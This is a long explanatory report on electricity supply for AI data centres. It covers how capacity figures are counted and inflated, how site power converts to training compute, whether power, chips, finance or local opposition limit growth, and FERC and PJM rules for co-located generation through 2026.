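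Data-centre demand can remain uncertain even after a utility has signed an agreement to serve it. PPL Electric, a Pennsylvania utility, told investors in August that it had service agreements covering about 20.7 GW of "potential" data-centre load (Utility Dive, 2026).

Connected capacity is the most power a site can draw once its lines and substation are running and the grid operator has approved it to switch on. In August, 17 large users in Texas, mostly data centres, had passed every check except that final approval. Their combined peak demand will be about 6.6 GW, but they will take around five years to reach it.

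The power delivered to a site is what passes through its meter at a given moment, and it can stay well below the connected capacity for years. Operators fill their buildings with servers gradually and often start with a larger grid connection than they need, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026).

Only part of that power reaches the chips, because cooling, lighting and electrical losses use some of it. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures this overhead as the site's total power divided by its IT load. Epoch AI uses 1.4 for a large AI data centre at peak, the average of an industry survey's 1.44 and a research firm's 1.35. Beacon Point's figures imply 1.42. PUE usually describes a whole year, but the peak matters more for planning because the connection has to supply enough power for the busiest and hottest hours.

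The IT load also includes more than GPUs. Switches and management computers add about 14% to the power the servers draw. Inside the servers, ordinary processors and other parts add 53% to what the GPUs draw. Multiplying the three ratios gives 2.44 watts of site power for every watt the GPUs use, so about 41% of the site's power reaches them. Epoch AI took these ratios largely from the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 systems, and real sites will vary.

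| Measure | Beacon Point |
|---|---|
| Grid power in the agreement with AEP Texas | 1,000 MW |
| IT load in both leases | 704 MW |
| Power for the GPUs alone, using Epoch AI's ratios | About 400 MW |
| Grid power needed for the first lease | About 500 MW |
| IT load in the first lease | 352 MW |
| Grid power reaching the campus in December 2026 | None; due in early 2027 |

All of these figures are correct, and a landlord can choose among them. But adding up announcements from several companies can give a total that is off by 40%, even if none of them exaggerated, because some count grid power and others count IT load.

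### How one tenant becomes several requests

Requested capacity is the least reliable measure, because developers ask for far more than they will build. In August 2026, requests to ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, came to about 474 GW, of which data centres accounted for about 90%. The total was more than five times ERCOT's record peak demand. In Britain, 140 proposed data centres could need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand, according to the IET, a professional body for engineers.

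Some of the excess comes from developers competing for the same tenant. Suppose a cloud company wants 500 MW and approaches four developers. None of them can offer a credible opening date without a place in a utility's queue, so each requests 500 MW. Two have a second site in reserve and request 500 MW for that as well. The utilities have six requests, totalling 3 GW, for one 500 MW project. Each developer may sincerely intend to build if it wins the tenant, but five of the six requests will not lead to a data centre.

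The utilities may struggle to see the overlap because the requests come from different companies, sometimes in different states, and developers often keep the tenant's name secret. This secrecy has also become a political issue. In August, Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, barred state agencies from making confidentiality agreements with data-centre developers.

A planner who knew that only one request in six was real could divide the total by six to estimate demand, but would still not know which of the six sites needed a substation. Building for all six wastes money, while waiting for the tenant to choose means the chosen site opens later.

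Charging for power requests helps reduce speculative ones. In July 2025, American Electric Power's Ohio utility began charging $10,000 to $100,000 to study a large project. The utility said this cut its forecast of large loads from 30 GW to 13 GW. The maximum fee is less than the rent Beacon Point's first lease brings in, on average, every hour and a half, so if the fee did remove 17 GW, the developers behind those requests cannot have been very committed to them. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association thinks the remaining forecast is still too high.

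Regulators elsewhere are asking for more proof that projects are real. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees transmission between states, wants regional grid operators to set stricter requirements for projects as they advance through the study process. Texas has gone further. Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data-centre proposals and halted new connections until it is done. ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, planned to deliver the audit on December 10, 2026. The first group of projects that ERCOT will study includes about 300 proposed data centres of at least 75 MW.

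The audit may show how much of the Texas queue is duplicate requests and how much is speculation by developers with no prospective tenant. For now, the best guide is the small number of projects close to opening. The 17 users awaiting final approval in August had a combined peak demand equal to about 1.4% of the queue.

### From megawatts to computing power

To estimate how much computing a site can do, one needs to know about its chips as well as its power. The calculation has three steps:

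- IT load = site power ÷ overhead ratio
- number of chips = IT load ÷ IT power per chip
- operations per second = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation

The IT power per chip includes the chip's share of the power used by the servers and networks around it. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach on real work. It falls short of 100% partly because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

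The first phase of Beacon Point has roughly 500 MW of grid power. Dividing this by 1.4 gives 357 MW, close to the 352 MW of IT load in the lease. Hut 8 has not said which chips the tenant will install, but the campus follows an Nvidia reference design, according to The Energy Mag's *Hut 8 Jumps 14% on $9.8 Billion Lease*, so Nvidia's newest GPU, Rubin, is a reasonable example.

Nvidia puts 40,000 Rubin GPUs in a 100 MW data centre, or one for every 2.5 kW. At that rate, 352 MW would support 140,800 of them. Each can perform up to 4 × 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so the site would have a peak speed of about 5.6 × 10^20 operations a second. At 40% utilisation, it would perform about 2.25 × 10^20.

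At that speed, 10^26 operations would take about 444,000 seconds, or just over five days. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than this amount. The 40% is an assumption, and at 20% the job would take about ten days.

Two other choices affect the answer, one of which is the number format. A developer can do much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process. Rubin's peak speed is then 17.5 × 10^15 operations a second, and the job would take about 28 hours.

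The other is the power per chip. Nvidia does not say whether its 100 MW covers the whole site or only the IT load. IT load seems more likely, because even 2.5 kW per GPU looks low compared with other figures. Hashrate Index, an industry site, lists a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs at about 190 to 230 kW, or 2.6 to 3.2 kW per GPU.

The table compares Rubin with Nvidia's previous chip, the GB300. *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, a specification page from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a total of 2.12 kW per GB300. That figure includes some cooling, so the table slightly understates how many GB300s would fit.

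| Chip and assumed power | Chips in 352 MW | Time for 10^26 operations, 16-bit | Time for 10^26 operations, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 at 2.12 kW | 166,000 | 7.0 days | 3.5 days |
| Rubin at 2.5 kW | 141,000 | 5.1 days | 1.2 days |
| Rubin at 3.2 kW | 110,000 | 6.6 days | 1.5 days |

The same building could therefore take from just over a day to a week. All the rows assume 40% utilisation and a site used for nothing else, but Beacon Point's tenant plans to use the site for both training and running finished models.

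The gain from newer chips is harder to determine when they run trained models, because it depends on how fast each user wants an answer. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports that Rubin produced about twice as many tokens, or pieces of text, per megawatt as the GB300 at speeds of up to 100 tokens a second for each user, and about four times as many at around 200. The Rubin results came from the neocloud CoreWeave, which tested a pre-production rack on an older model, and SemiAnalysis had not verified them.

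Nvidia's chart shows a tenfold gain, but it compares Rubin with an older chip, the GB200, running software from 2025. Better software has since made the GB200 faster, so a tenant can get more computing from the same megawatt without replacing any equipment.

Under a 15-year lease of 352 MW, the landlord supplies the same amount of power throughout, while the computing capacity inside the building could multiply several times.

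### How much capacity is on the way

JLL, a property-services company that brokers leases and arranges finance for data centres, publishes some of the most detailed figures for North America. In August, it reported that the market had absorbed 25 GW in the first half of 2026, double the figure for the same period of 2025 (Steele, 2026, *Data center demand exceeds expectations as H1 2026 absorption hits record*). Another 66 GW was under construction, 95% of it already committed to users. The vacancy rate was 1%, as it had been for three years.

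In property, "absorption" usually means the space tenants newly occupy over a period, minus the space they leave. JLL's announcement does not define the term, but 25 GW cannot be the increase in power drawn by running computers. Goldman Sachs, as reported by Utility Dive, puts the power demand of all American data centres at 31 GW in 2025. Adding 25 GW in six months would have nearly doubled that demand.

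Most of JLL's 25 GW must therefore be space that tenants have reserved but not yet moved into. JLL supports this reading by reporting that tenants signing now are contracting for delivery in 2028. The figure is good evidence of what companies expect to need in 2028, but not of how much computing they did in 2026.

The 95% may also overstate how much rental space has a tenant. JLL counts 28 GW of data centres under construction that their owners will occupy, and these are committed by definition. If the 66 GW includes them, about 3.3 GW of the remaining 38 GW was still available, and the share of rental space with a tenant was about 91%, which is still very high.

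A vacancy rate of 1% means that 99% of the space is leased. A leased hall counts as occupied even if its computers are idle or not yet installed.

JLL has an interest in a market that looks tight, because it earns fees when tenants sign leases and landlords borrow. Steele, for instance, notes that AI companies lease from hyperscalers while neoclouds supply hyperscalers, and attributes this to scarcity "rather than systemic risk", although it could reflect both. These chains of tenants also create another risk of double counting, if a survey includes both the neocloud's lease from a landlord and the hyperscaler's lease from the neocloud.

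The IEA measures electricity used over a year, which avoids most of these problems. In April it estimated that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, up 17% in a year, and that use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50%. World consumption was 28,600 terawatt-hours, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, so data centres used about 1.7% of it. The IEA expects them to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3% of the total.

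The IEA expects annual electricity use by data centres worldwide to rise from 485 to 950 terawatt-hours in five years, which means average demand would rise from 55 GW to 108 GW. That increase of about 53 GW is smaller than the 66 GW JLL counts already under construction in North America alone. Both figures can be right if many sites open late, fill slowly or run below their maximum. Treating the capacity of buildings as their electricity use can therefore greatly inflate a forecast.

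### The case that power is the limit

Many people in the industry believe power now determines how fast AI computing can grow. Mona Dajani, a lawyer who works on energy and data-centre projects, told Utility Dive that power had "become the gating issue for AI". In *Multiscale Grid Intelligence to Fight AI Data Centre Grid Defection*, Morstyn, Zhou and Whitfield cite an analysis in which Epoch AI expected power to be the main bottleneck until 2030, ahead of chip supply.

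Companies want more computing than they can get. They can buy chips, but a new grid connection takes years. A data centre needs both to open, so the supply of power limits how much computing there will be.

This explains fairly convincingly where and when a new site can open. It explains the total amount of computing less convincingly, because some chip components are also scarce and newer chips do more with the same power.

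Good evidence supports the claim about demand. Between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, revenue grew by 28% at Amazon's cloud business and by 63% at Google's. The IEA found that the main AI model providers had reported a fivefold rise in revenue over a year. Rents have risen by about 9% a year since 2020. JLL says they haven't risen faster, despite so little vacant space, because developers keep prices competitive to sign tenants years in advance.

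Some of this demand depends on the circular financing described earlier. That makes it easier to reverse, but while it lasts, the companies involved still need buildings and power.

### Chips and memory

The claim that chips are available was stronger in 2024, when Epoch AI published its analysis. By April 2026 the IEA was reporting a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip. The shortage had developed over the previous six months, and the IEA expected it to last until at least the end of 2027. A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of this memory, so filling Beacon Point's first phase at Nvidia's density would take about 40 million gigabytes.

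Rubin is in production and Nvidia lists it as available, so the shortage has not stopped sales. But chip supply would become the limit if developers built every data centre they have requested power for. At 40,000 GPUs per 100 MW, the data centres in the Texas queue alone would need about 170 million GPUs. By comparison, Japan's new national AI data centre will have 27,500.

One way to tell whether power or chips are scarcer is to check which is sitting idle. A shortage of power should leave companies with chips in storage, while a shortage of chips should leave halls with power but no servers. Companies rarely publish figures for either, and a vacancy rate doesn't measure how many powered halls lack servers, for the reason given above.

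The supply of chips also affects how much a shortage of power matters. By the estimates in the table, replacing GB300s with Rubins in the same 352 MW building would more than double its speed on 8-bit training, and might almost triple it. A company that could not get another megawatt for five years could still add a lot of computing capacity if it could buy the new chips. For 16-bit work the gain would be much smaller, between 6% and 36%.

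### Connections, turbines and transformers

Grid connections take years. Morstyn and colleagues cite a report by the research group Ember, which found that data centres wait an average of four years in Europe, and seven to ten in established hubs such as Britain, Ireland and the Netherlands. Bloomberg reported waits of four to seven years in Virginia. Some new British projects have target dates in the mid-2030s.

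Hut 8's December tenant appears to be paying a high rent for a site with a live connection, and may in effect be paying to skip this queue.

A shortage of power, however, can mean several different things. Britain pays wind farms close to £1 billion a year to switch off because the grid cannot always carry their electricity from the north to the south-east, where demand is high. A data centre near London can therefore wait years for power while generators elsewhere have some to spare. In that case, the country lacks transmission lines, and more power stations in the north would not help.

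New transmission lines take 5 to 15 years to build in the United States and Europe. Average waits for cables and for transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, have nearly doubled since 2021, as have the costs of this equipment. Some of the delay is therefore a manufacturing problem, like the shortage of memory, and investment in new factories can ease it.

Developers can avoid some of the wait by generating electricity themselves. The AI company xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 112 days, with 150 MW of gas turbines and an 8 MW grid connection. But orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and the wait for an efficient combined-cycle plant, which uses its waste heat to generate more electricity, is now three to four years. Smaller gas engines take one to two years. The IEA doubts that on-site gas is necessarily faster for the industry as a whole.

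A shortage of workers may also limit supply, but this is not well established. Utility Dive lists labour among the industry's concerns but gives no figures, and late projects such as the remaining buildings at Abilene could have many causes.

### Money after the autumn

Power can limit supply only while someone is willing to pay for the buildings. The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and in April the IEA expected that to rise by another 75% in 2026. It judged that data-centre investment had become too large for companies to fund from their own balance sheets, and that the pace of investment would depend on investor sentiment in financial markets.

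Financing was still easy to get in the summer. JLL counted $250 billion of AI-related bonds in the first half of 2026, including $32 billion from companies with weaker credit ratings. Developers whose tenants lacked a strong rating paid about two to three percentage points more for construction loans than those building for hyperscalers.

Weaker companies have faced higher borrowing costs since AI shares fell in the autumn, but this should have only a modest effect on construction as long as loans remain available. In December, after the November falls, Hut 8 signed a lease that will bring in an average of $400 million a year. If it borrowed $1.5 billion for the project, an extra three percentage points of interest would cost it $45 million a year, which would hurt its profits but probably not stop the building.

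The greater danger is that lenders refuse to lend at all, and neoclouds are the most exposed to it. CoreWeave had promised over $56 billion in data-centre rent and earned more than 70% of its revenue from Microsoft and Nvidia, according to a November 2025 paper by Advait Arun of the Center for Public Enterprise, a think tank. If one of those customers cut back, a lender might reasonably hesitate to finance CoreWeave's next building, even if the site had plenty of power.

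A single lease signed in December is weak evidence that the market has held up. Construction figures would not settle the question yet either, because most sites now being built had tenants and much of their funding before the falls. If finance now limits supply, the first sign will probably be fewer new leases for 2028 and 2029.

### Local refusal

A site with power, chips and money may still lack permission. Steele reports that 79% of Americans support American leadership in AI, but only 14% support data-centre development in their own community. JLL's announcement does not cite a poll for these figures or give the question wording or number of respondents.

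The 65-point difference, which JLL presents as a threat to the industry, is between answers to two different questions. Someone could consistently want the United States to lead in AI and not want a data centre next door. The 14% also does not mean that the other 86% are opposed, since some may have no opinion. Still, JLL has little reason to exaggerate the opposition, because it would benefit from more construction.

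Official decisions are better evidence. In August 2026 the National League of Cities, an association of local governments, counted at least 81 cities and counties with temporary bans on new data centre development. That is a small share of the United States, which has more than 3,000 counties and many more towns and cities. How much the bans matter depends on whether those places have the land and grid connections that developers want.

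Developers can often build elsewhere. JLL finds that 77% of the capacity under development is in newer markets such as West Texas, Ohio and Louisiana, though cheap land and available power would attract developers there anyway.

Opposition at state level is harder to avoid. Pennsylvania now offers faster environmental permits to data centres of more than 25 MW that agree to bring new power supplies and pay their full grid costs. If a developer refuses, the state will not consider its application until it has all its local permits, which gives each local authority more influence over the timetable. Shapiro said the state had seen "an unacceptable number of speculative proposals".

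The Texas pause affects more capacity, because the state has 26 GW of data centres in operation or under construction, the most in the country. Besides the audit, ERCOT has to review how data centres and cryptocurrency sites of 25 MW or more affect their communities. It has already said it will miss the April 2027 deadline for its first group of connection studies. Even the 17 users that need only final approval must go through the new checks, so the immediate cause of their wait for power is now a political decision.

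## Power from the grid and from the site

Developers who cannot get a grid connection soon enough often plan to generate some or all of their own electricity. On-site generators can get the computers running earlier, but if they fail, the site needs another supply or has to shut computers down. American regulators have spent nearly two years considering what a site with its own power plant should pay for the right to use the grid as backup.

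### Four ways to supply a site

The simplest arrangement is for a data centre to take all its power from the grid, as the Stargate campus in Saline Township, Michigan, will do. Many power plants feed the same network, and the grid operator keeps some of them in reserve. When one fails, others raise their output, and the data centre normally keeps running. If a failed line or substation cuts off the supply, batteries run the computers for a few minutes while back-up generators start. The developer pays the utility's charges and does not have to buy a power plant, but may wait years for the connection.

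In the second arrangement, the developer runs the site on turbines or engines until the grid connection arrives, then keeps them as back-up or removes them. Crusoe appears to have done this at Abilene with its 360 MW of turbines. Until the connection is live, a failed turbine leaves the site short of power, and the operator has to start a spare, draw on batteries or shut down some computers. The developer also has to pay for both the generators and the connection, but opening earlier can justify the expense. The first lease at Hut 8's Beacon Point campus will bring in about $54 million a month on average, so opening a similar building six months early would be worth over $300 million in rent.

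A third kind of site relies permanently on its own power plant and uses the grid for the shortfall. Crusoe's original plan for Wyoming, which combined fuel cells, gas turbines and grid power, was of this kind. If a generator fails, the site draws more from the grid, provided its contract allows this. A small grid connection may also come sooner than a large one, but only if the utility agrees to plan for the shortfall rather than the site's full demand.

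The Stargate campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will have no grid connection and will run on its own gas-fired microgrid. Its developer avoids the connection queue but has to provide all the backup generators itself. Ten 50 MW turbines can supply a 500 MW site, but the site needs twelve to keep running if one fails while another is being maintained. That is 20% more capacity than it uses. With 250 MW units, it would need four instead of two, which doubles the cost. Many small generators therefore tend to suit sites without a grid connection better than a few large ones, although large ones use fuel more efficiently.

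### What on-site gas costs and emits

SB Energy's $33 billion power plant for OpenAI's Ohio campus would cost about $3.3 million per megawatt if it supplies all of the 10 GW announced. At that price, 500 MW of generation would cost $1.65 billion. Based on the Cleary Gottlieb memorandum, a building that could use 500 MW would cost roughly $3 billion to $5 billion, or $7 billion to $11 billion with its chips. The power plant would therefore add about 33% to 55% to a landlord's cost for the building, but about 15% to 24% to the cost of the whole project.

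Fuel costs depend on the type of plant. An efficient combined-cycle plant burns about 6.5 to 7 million British thermal units (Btu) of gas for each megawatt-hour, and a small turbine burns about 9 to 10 million. If gas costs $4 per million Btu, fuel for each megawatt-hour costs $26 to $28 with the combined-cycle plant and $36 to $40 with the small turbine. But the wait for a combined-cycle plant is three to four years, so a developer in a hurry may accept the turbine's higher fuel costs.

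Burning a million Btu of gas releases about 53 kg of carbon dioxide. A combined-cycle plant therefore emits about 0.35 tonnes per megawatt-hour, close to the American grid's average, and a small turbine about 0.5 tonnes. The grid average probably understates the emissions from supplying a new data centre from the grid, because gas and coal plants usually meet extra demand, while wind, solar and nuclear plants already produce what they can.

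Emissions depend at least as much on how often the turbines run. At 0.5 tonnes per megawatt-hour, Abilene's 360 MW of turbines would emit about 1.6 million tonnes a year at full output, but only about 80,000 tonnes if they ran 5% of the time as back-up.

xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, is a well-documented case of a supposedly temporary gas supply. It opened in 2024 with gas turbines and a very small grid connection. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal campaign group, counted 35 turbines in aerial photographs, with a combined capacity of about 420 MW. It argued that xAI needed air-pollution permits for them, because gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. County officials had treated them as temporary equipment that could run for up to 364 days without a permit. A 150 MW substation began serving the site that May, and xAI started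 to remove some of the turbines. In July the county health department gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines, with a capacity of 247 MW. The grid connection had arrived, but a good deal of the gas generation stayed.

### A 500 MW data centre beside a 400 MW plant

Suppose a data centre that draws a steady 500 MW stands beside a 400 MW power plant, and both connect to the grid at the same point. While the plant runs at full output, the site takes 100 MW from the grid. The data centre counts as a 100 MW customer if its demand is measured net of the plant's output, and as a 500 MW customer if it is measured gross.

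If the plant trips (shuts down suddenly), the computers still need 500 MW. Unless something disconnects them, the draw on the grid jumps from 100 MW to 500 MW almost at once. A grid operator that planned for 100 MW might not have the lines or spare generation to supply the other 400 MW.

Whether the site's load is counted gross or net also affects its bill. Large users pay for transmission (the high-voltage lines) and for capacity (keeping power plants available when demand is highest). At round figures of $60,000 per megawatt a year for transmission and $120,000 for capacity, the site would pay $90 million a year if counted gross and $18 million if counted net.

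Net treatment saves the data centre and the plant together about $24 million a year, which is the transmission charge on 400 MW. The $72 million difference overstates the saving because it leaves out what the plant could earn by selling capacity. If the data centre buys capacity for its full 500 MW, the plant can sell its own 400 MW to the market for about $48 million. If the site is counted net, the plant cannot sell that capacity because the data centre is already relying on it.

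A campus like the first phase of Beacon Point, which needs about 500 MW from the grid, earns its landlord that much rent in two weeks. A developer should therefore care far more about how soon the site can open than about the transmission charge.

### Should the site pay for 100 MW or 500 MW?

Utilities build lines and substations for the most power that customers will draw. Supporters of net treatment argue that a data centre with its own power plant draws little from the grid, so it causes little of that cost and should pay only for what it causes. They also argue that a site that needs only 100 MW from the grid should need fewer new lines than one that needs 500 MW, and should be able to connect sooner. David Rosner, a commissioner at FERC, the federal energy regulator, argued that FERC should let a large user connect straight to a power plant if it runs in a way that reduces the grid's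 costs, according to *FERC Charts a New Path for Large Load Co-Location in PJM*, a summary by the law firm Sidley.

Almost everyone accepts that customers should pay for the costs they cause, but there is disagreement about whether the site needs only 100 MW. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C., argued that it needs more. PJM wrote its netting rules for much smaller users, such as a warehouse with solar panels. It told FERC that a large data centre could net its demand to zero, pay nothing, and still "lean on the PJM system" whenever its own power plant was out. FERC's *Order on Show Cause Proceeding, Directing Compliance Filings, Establishing Paper Hearing* (2025) sets out these arguments and the replies to them.

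Supporters reply that the site can give up its claim to back-up power. Protection equipment can detect that the plant has tripped and disconnect 400 MW of computers before they draw on the grid. PJM answered that such equipment sometimes fails, and a large load would then draw a lot of power without warning. It thought that a few such sites might be tolerable but that the risk would grow with their number.

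Constellation, a power company that had filed a complaint about PJM's rules, submitted evidence from Steven Herling, who once directed PJM's transmission planning. Herling pointed out that the protection has a primary and a secondary system, so the grid would be in trouble only if the plant and both systems failed together. If each system failed once in every thousand trips, and the failures were unrelated, both would fail once in a million trips. This argument is convincing for one well-built site, but two systems with the same design or the same wrong setting could fail together. PJM's concern is therefore more serious across a whole region, where dozens of sites may have copied the design.

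Even a site that never draws power from the grid benefits from being connected to it. A data centre's demand changes constantly, and its on-site plant cannot match every change. The grid absorbs the difference and keeps the frequency at 60 cycles a second, a service called regulation. The site also depends on black start, the ability of certain plants to restart the system after a blackout, because many plants cannot restart without outside power. PJM noted that a nuclear plant cannot run as a microgrid.

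Net treatment may describe the burden on power lines fairly well, but it leaves out most of the effect on electricity supply when the data centre uses an existing plant. Suppose the 400 MW plant already sells its electricity to other users. If the data centre takes all of that output and another 100 MW from the grid, everyone else has 500 MW less. They would lose the same amount if the data centre had no plant and took all 500 MW from the grid. If the developer builds a new plant, they lose only 100 MW.

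Co-location and an ordinary connection both take 500 MW, so that effect is not a reason to treat co-location worse. FERC sees speed as the special difficulty, because a data centre beside an existing plant can start using its power before anyone has built a replacement. An owner might also argue that a long contract with a data centre keeps open a plant that would otherwise have closed, but this has to be shown for each plant.

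The dispute can affect contracts, as it did at Amazon's data centre beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Talen, the plant's owner, told FERC that the data centre was not a grid customer and had no right to back-up power. Talen later announced that the arrangement would move in front of the meter, so Amazon would take its power through the grid.

### The federal proposal and the December order

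The US Department of Energy can propose rules to FERC, which decides how to act on them. On October 23, 2025, the Department sent FERC a proposal for connecting loads of more than 20 MW, including hybrid facilities. According to the law firm White & Case, the Department asserted that FERC has jurisdiction over these connections, although states have traditionally overseen how retail customers connect.

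The Department wanted grid operators to study a hybrid facility according to the requested amount of power to be drawn from the grid or sent to it. In the example, that would be a 100 MW withdrawal. This is close to net treatment, but the site would have to install equipment to keep it within the agreed amount.

FERC was already examining the same problem in PJM, where developers had asked for studies of nearly 8.5 GW of co-located load by November 2024, according to Sidley. On December 18, 2025, FERC found PJM's existing rules unjust and unreasonable, the legal test for replacing them. In its summary, FERC faulted the rules mainly for being unclear about what a co-located site must do and pay, and for offering nothing suited to a site willing to limit its use of the grid.

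PJM had described eight ways to serve co-located loads and opposed three of them. One was netting, and the other two relied on protection equipment to isolate the load. FERC agreed with PJM about netting for large loads but disagreed about protection equipment and based two new services on it.

A co-located site can still choose ordinary network service, which gives it the right to draw its full demand at any time. In return, it pays for its gross demand. FERC ordered PJM to add three alternatives:

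- Interim non-firm service is for a site that wants full network service but is waiting for new lines. Non-firm means that PJM may cut the supply when the system is short. The site pays the full transmission rate but no capacity charge.
- Firm contract demand service guarantees a fixed number of megawatts. PJM plans lines and buys capacity for that amount only, and the site may not draw more.
- Non-firm contract demand service provides power when the grid has room. A site can reserve it for anything from an hour to a month, for example while its plant is closed for maintenance.

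Applied to the example, the services give quite different results when the plant trips.

| Service | Demand PJM plans to meet at all times | After the 400 MW plant trips |
|---|---|---|
| Network service | 500 MW | The grid supplies all 500 MW |
| Interim non-firm service for 500 MW | None until the new lines are ready | The grid supplies what it can, and PJM may cut the site off |
| Firm contract demand of 100 MW | 100 MW | The site must cut its draw by 400 MW at once |
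| Firm contract demand of 100 MW, plus 400 MW of non-firm service already reserved | 100 MW | The grid supplies 500 MW in normal conditions, but only 100 MW in an emergency |

In the third case, the operator would have to start back-up generators or shut down computers. Some computing can slow down on request, but a trip comes with almost no notice.

At the prices assumed above, firm service for 100 MW would cost $18 million a year, the same as under netting. The site would also pay for regulation and black start on its gross demand of 500 MW. Unlike under netting, PJM would have no obligation to supply the other 400 MW. FERC has in effect let developers pay the net price if they give up the right to grid power for the rest of their demand.

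The order also dealt with existing plants. An owner that wants to supply a data centre from one must pay for any grid upgrades needed to protect other customers, and cannot begin until the upgrades are in service. This protects the lines and keeps other customers from paying for the upgrades, but it does not replace the electricity the plant used to sell. An owner that wants none of these services can disconnect the plant from the grid altogether and supply only the data centre.

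### The June orders

On June 18, 2026, FERC issued two sets of orders that upheld most of the December decision on rehearing and filled in many of its terms (FERC, 2026). National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation* (2026) describes them in detail.

FERC limited the load that a customer can net at one location to 50 MW. Even if the site in the example qualified for netting, it would count as at least 450 MW. Contracts already in place on December 18, 2025, can keep the old terms. FERC also exempted some factories that use both the heat and the electricity from their generators, if they stop drawing power whenever their generators stop.

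PJM wanted each site to reserve enough firm and non-firm service to cover its whole demand. The site in the example would have needed 100 MW of firm service and 400 MW of non-firm. FERC rejected this and let customers reserve as little as they like, including nothing. A developer willing to run the site at 460 MW could reserve only 60 MW. FERC also told the companies that own the lines to charge less for non-firm service than for firm.

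The penalties are meant to make the limits credible. A site that draws more power than it has reserved during any five-minute interval pays a penalty for that hour, based on twice the firm rate, with higher charges for repeated breaches. If its protection equipment malfunctions, PJM can suspend its service for up to 120 days, and after a second malfunction PJM ends its access to the new services. For a company with billions of dollars of chips on the site, losing service is a much stronger threat than a fine. FERC also requires protection schemes to be fully redundant, which addresses part of PJM's original objection.

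It remained undecided whether an interim customer could keep using the plant next door when PJM cuts its grid supply. FERC had suggested in December that the customer might, if PJM's rules allowed it, but PJM (2026) argued in April that the customer should lose access. In a shortage, PJM would want the plant's electricity for everyone, while the developer would say it had built beside the plant to have power at such times.

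PJM proposed to start the new services on June 1, 2029, because it has to change its software and its capacity market. FERC urged it to consider an earlier date. A service that starts in three years is of little use to a developer who chooses co-location to open quickly.

The second set of June orders extended the inquiry beyond co-location in PJM. FERC told six regional grid operators, including those for California, New York and New England, to justify their rules for large loads or propose better ones. In the order to PJM, FERC (2026) described "a host of urgent challenges" in serving so many large loads while keeping power reliable and affordable. According to Howland's *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* (2026), Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators failed to act, and called this "a statement of duty".

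FERC chose separate orders over a single national rule because its chairman, Laura Swett, thought they would be faster. The orders don't cover regions without a regional operator, though White & Case notes that FERC has kept the Department's proposal open for possible action there. Most of Texas is also outside FERC's authority. A 2025 Texas law requires the state regulator's approval before a new large load can co-locate with an existing power plant, which addresses the loss of supply more directly than FERC's order does.

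### The plan FERC rejected in October

Co-location rules alone would not give PJM enough electricity. The day before the December order, PJM announced that its latest capacity auction had set a record price and still fallen short of its reliability target. Sidley reports that several commissioners called the result "sobering" and stressed that co-location could not solve the shortage by itself.

PJM responded with a plan for new large loads in general, defined as those with a peak demand of 50 MW or more. Its board set out the design in the *Framework for Service During Periods of Insufficient Resource Adequacy* (2026) in July, and PJM filed the plan with FERC on August 13. A developer that did not bring new generating capacity to match its demand could still connect, but PJM would cut its supply before other customers' when power ran short.

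In the filing, PJM (2026) proposed to count only new capacity, adjusted for how reliably a plant can deliver it. For example, a new 400 MW plant rated at 80% would count as 320 MW, and an existing plant would count as zero. The plan therefore addressed the main weakness of net treatment, which is that a data centre can take electricity away from other users without adding any.

Under PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026), PJM would first warn utilities that reserves were low, then tell them how much demand to cut in their areas. Data centres with back-up generators could switch to them and keep computing. According to POWER Magazine, these cuts would come after PJM had called on available power plants and cut certain non-firm services, but before it reduced demand under its existing emergency programmes. From the 2029/30 auction, PJM would also stop buying capacity for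 new large loads that did not bring their own, so that their demand did not raise the price for everyone else.

On October 9, 2026, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan for connecting large loads to the grid. FERC found that the plan intruded on the states' jurisdiction and appeared to be discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, 2026). It kept two small parts of the plan, and ten days earlier it had frozen PJM's emergency auction of power for data centres (Marcellus Drilling News, *Strike Two*, 2026).

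The objection about jurisdiction is that states regulate the service local utilities give their customers, and PJM's plan would have required utilities to treat one group of those customers differently in an emergency, whether or not their state agreed. The objection about discrimination is probably that the plan would have treated customers differently based only on when they arrived. For example, if two identical 500 MW data centres stood side by side, PJM would cut off the newer one first.

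PJM can argue that the newer data centre turned a sufficient supply into a shortage, and that households should not lose power because of it. But the older data centre adds just as much to demand on a hot afternoon. Cutting power to both would be easier to defend as equal treatment, though it would take firm service away from a customer that had already paid for it.

The October decision is consistent with FERC's December order, although that order allowed PJM to cut off some data centres early. The order created services that customers could choose in return for lower charges or an earlier start, whereas PJM's August plan would have imposed the cuts on any new large load that lacked its own supply.

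Five grid operators had submitted new proposals to FERC for connecting large loads by mid-November (Patel, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*, 2026). PJM now wants to study requests from large loads and power plants in a single one-year review. Other operators focused on flexible demand, rules for bringing new capacity, and clearer information about costs (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026).

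A joint review could help the site in the example. If PJM studies the plant and the data centre separately, it may look for room on the grid to carry 400 MW away from the site and 500 MW into it. If PJM studies them together, they might need lines for only 100 MW, as long as the data centre accepts a limit on how much it draws from the grid. The review would not add any electricity supply. The proposals about bringing new capacity may face the same objections that FERC raised in October.

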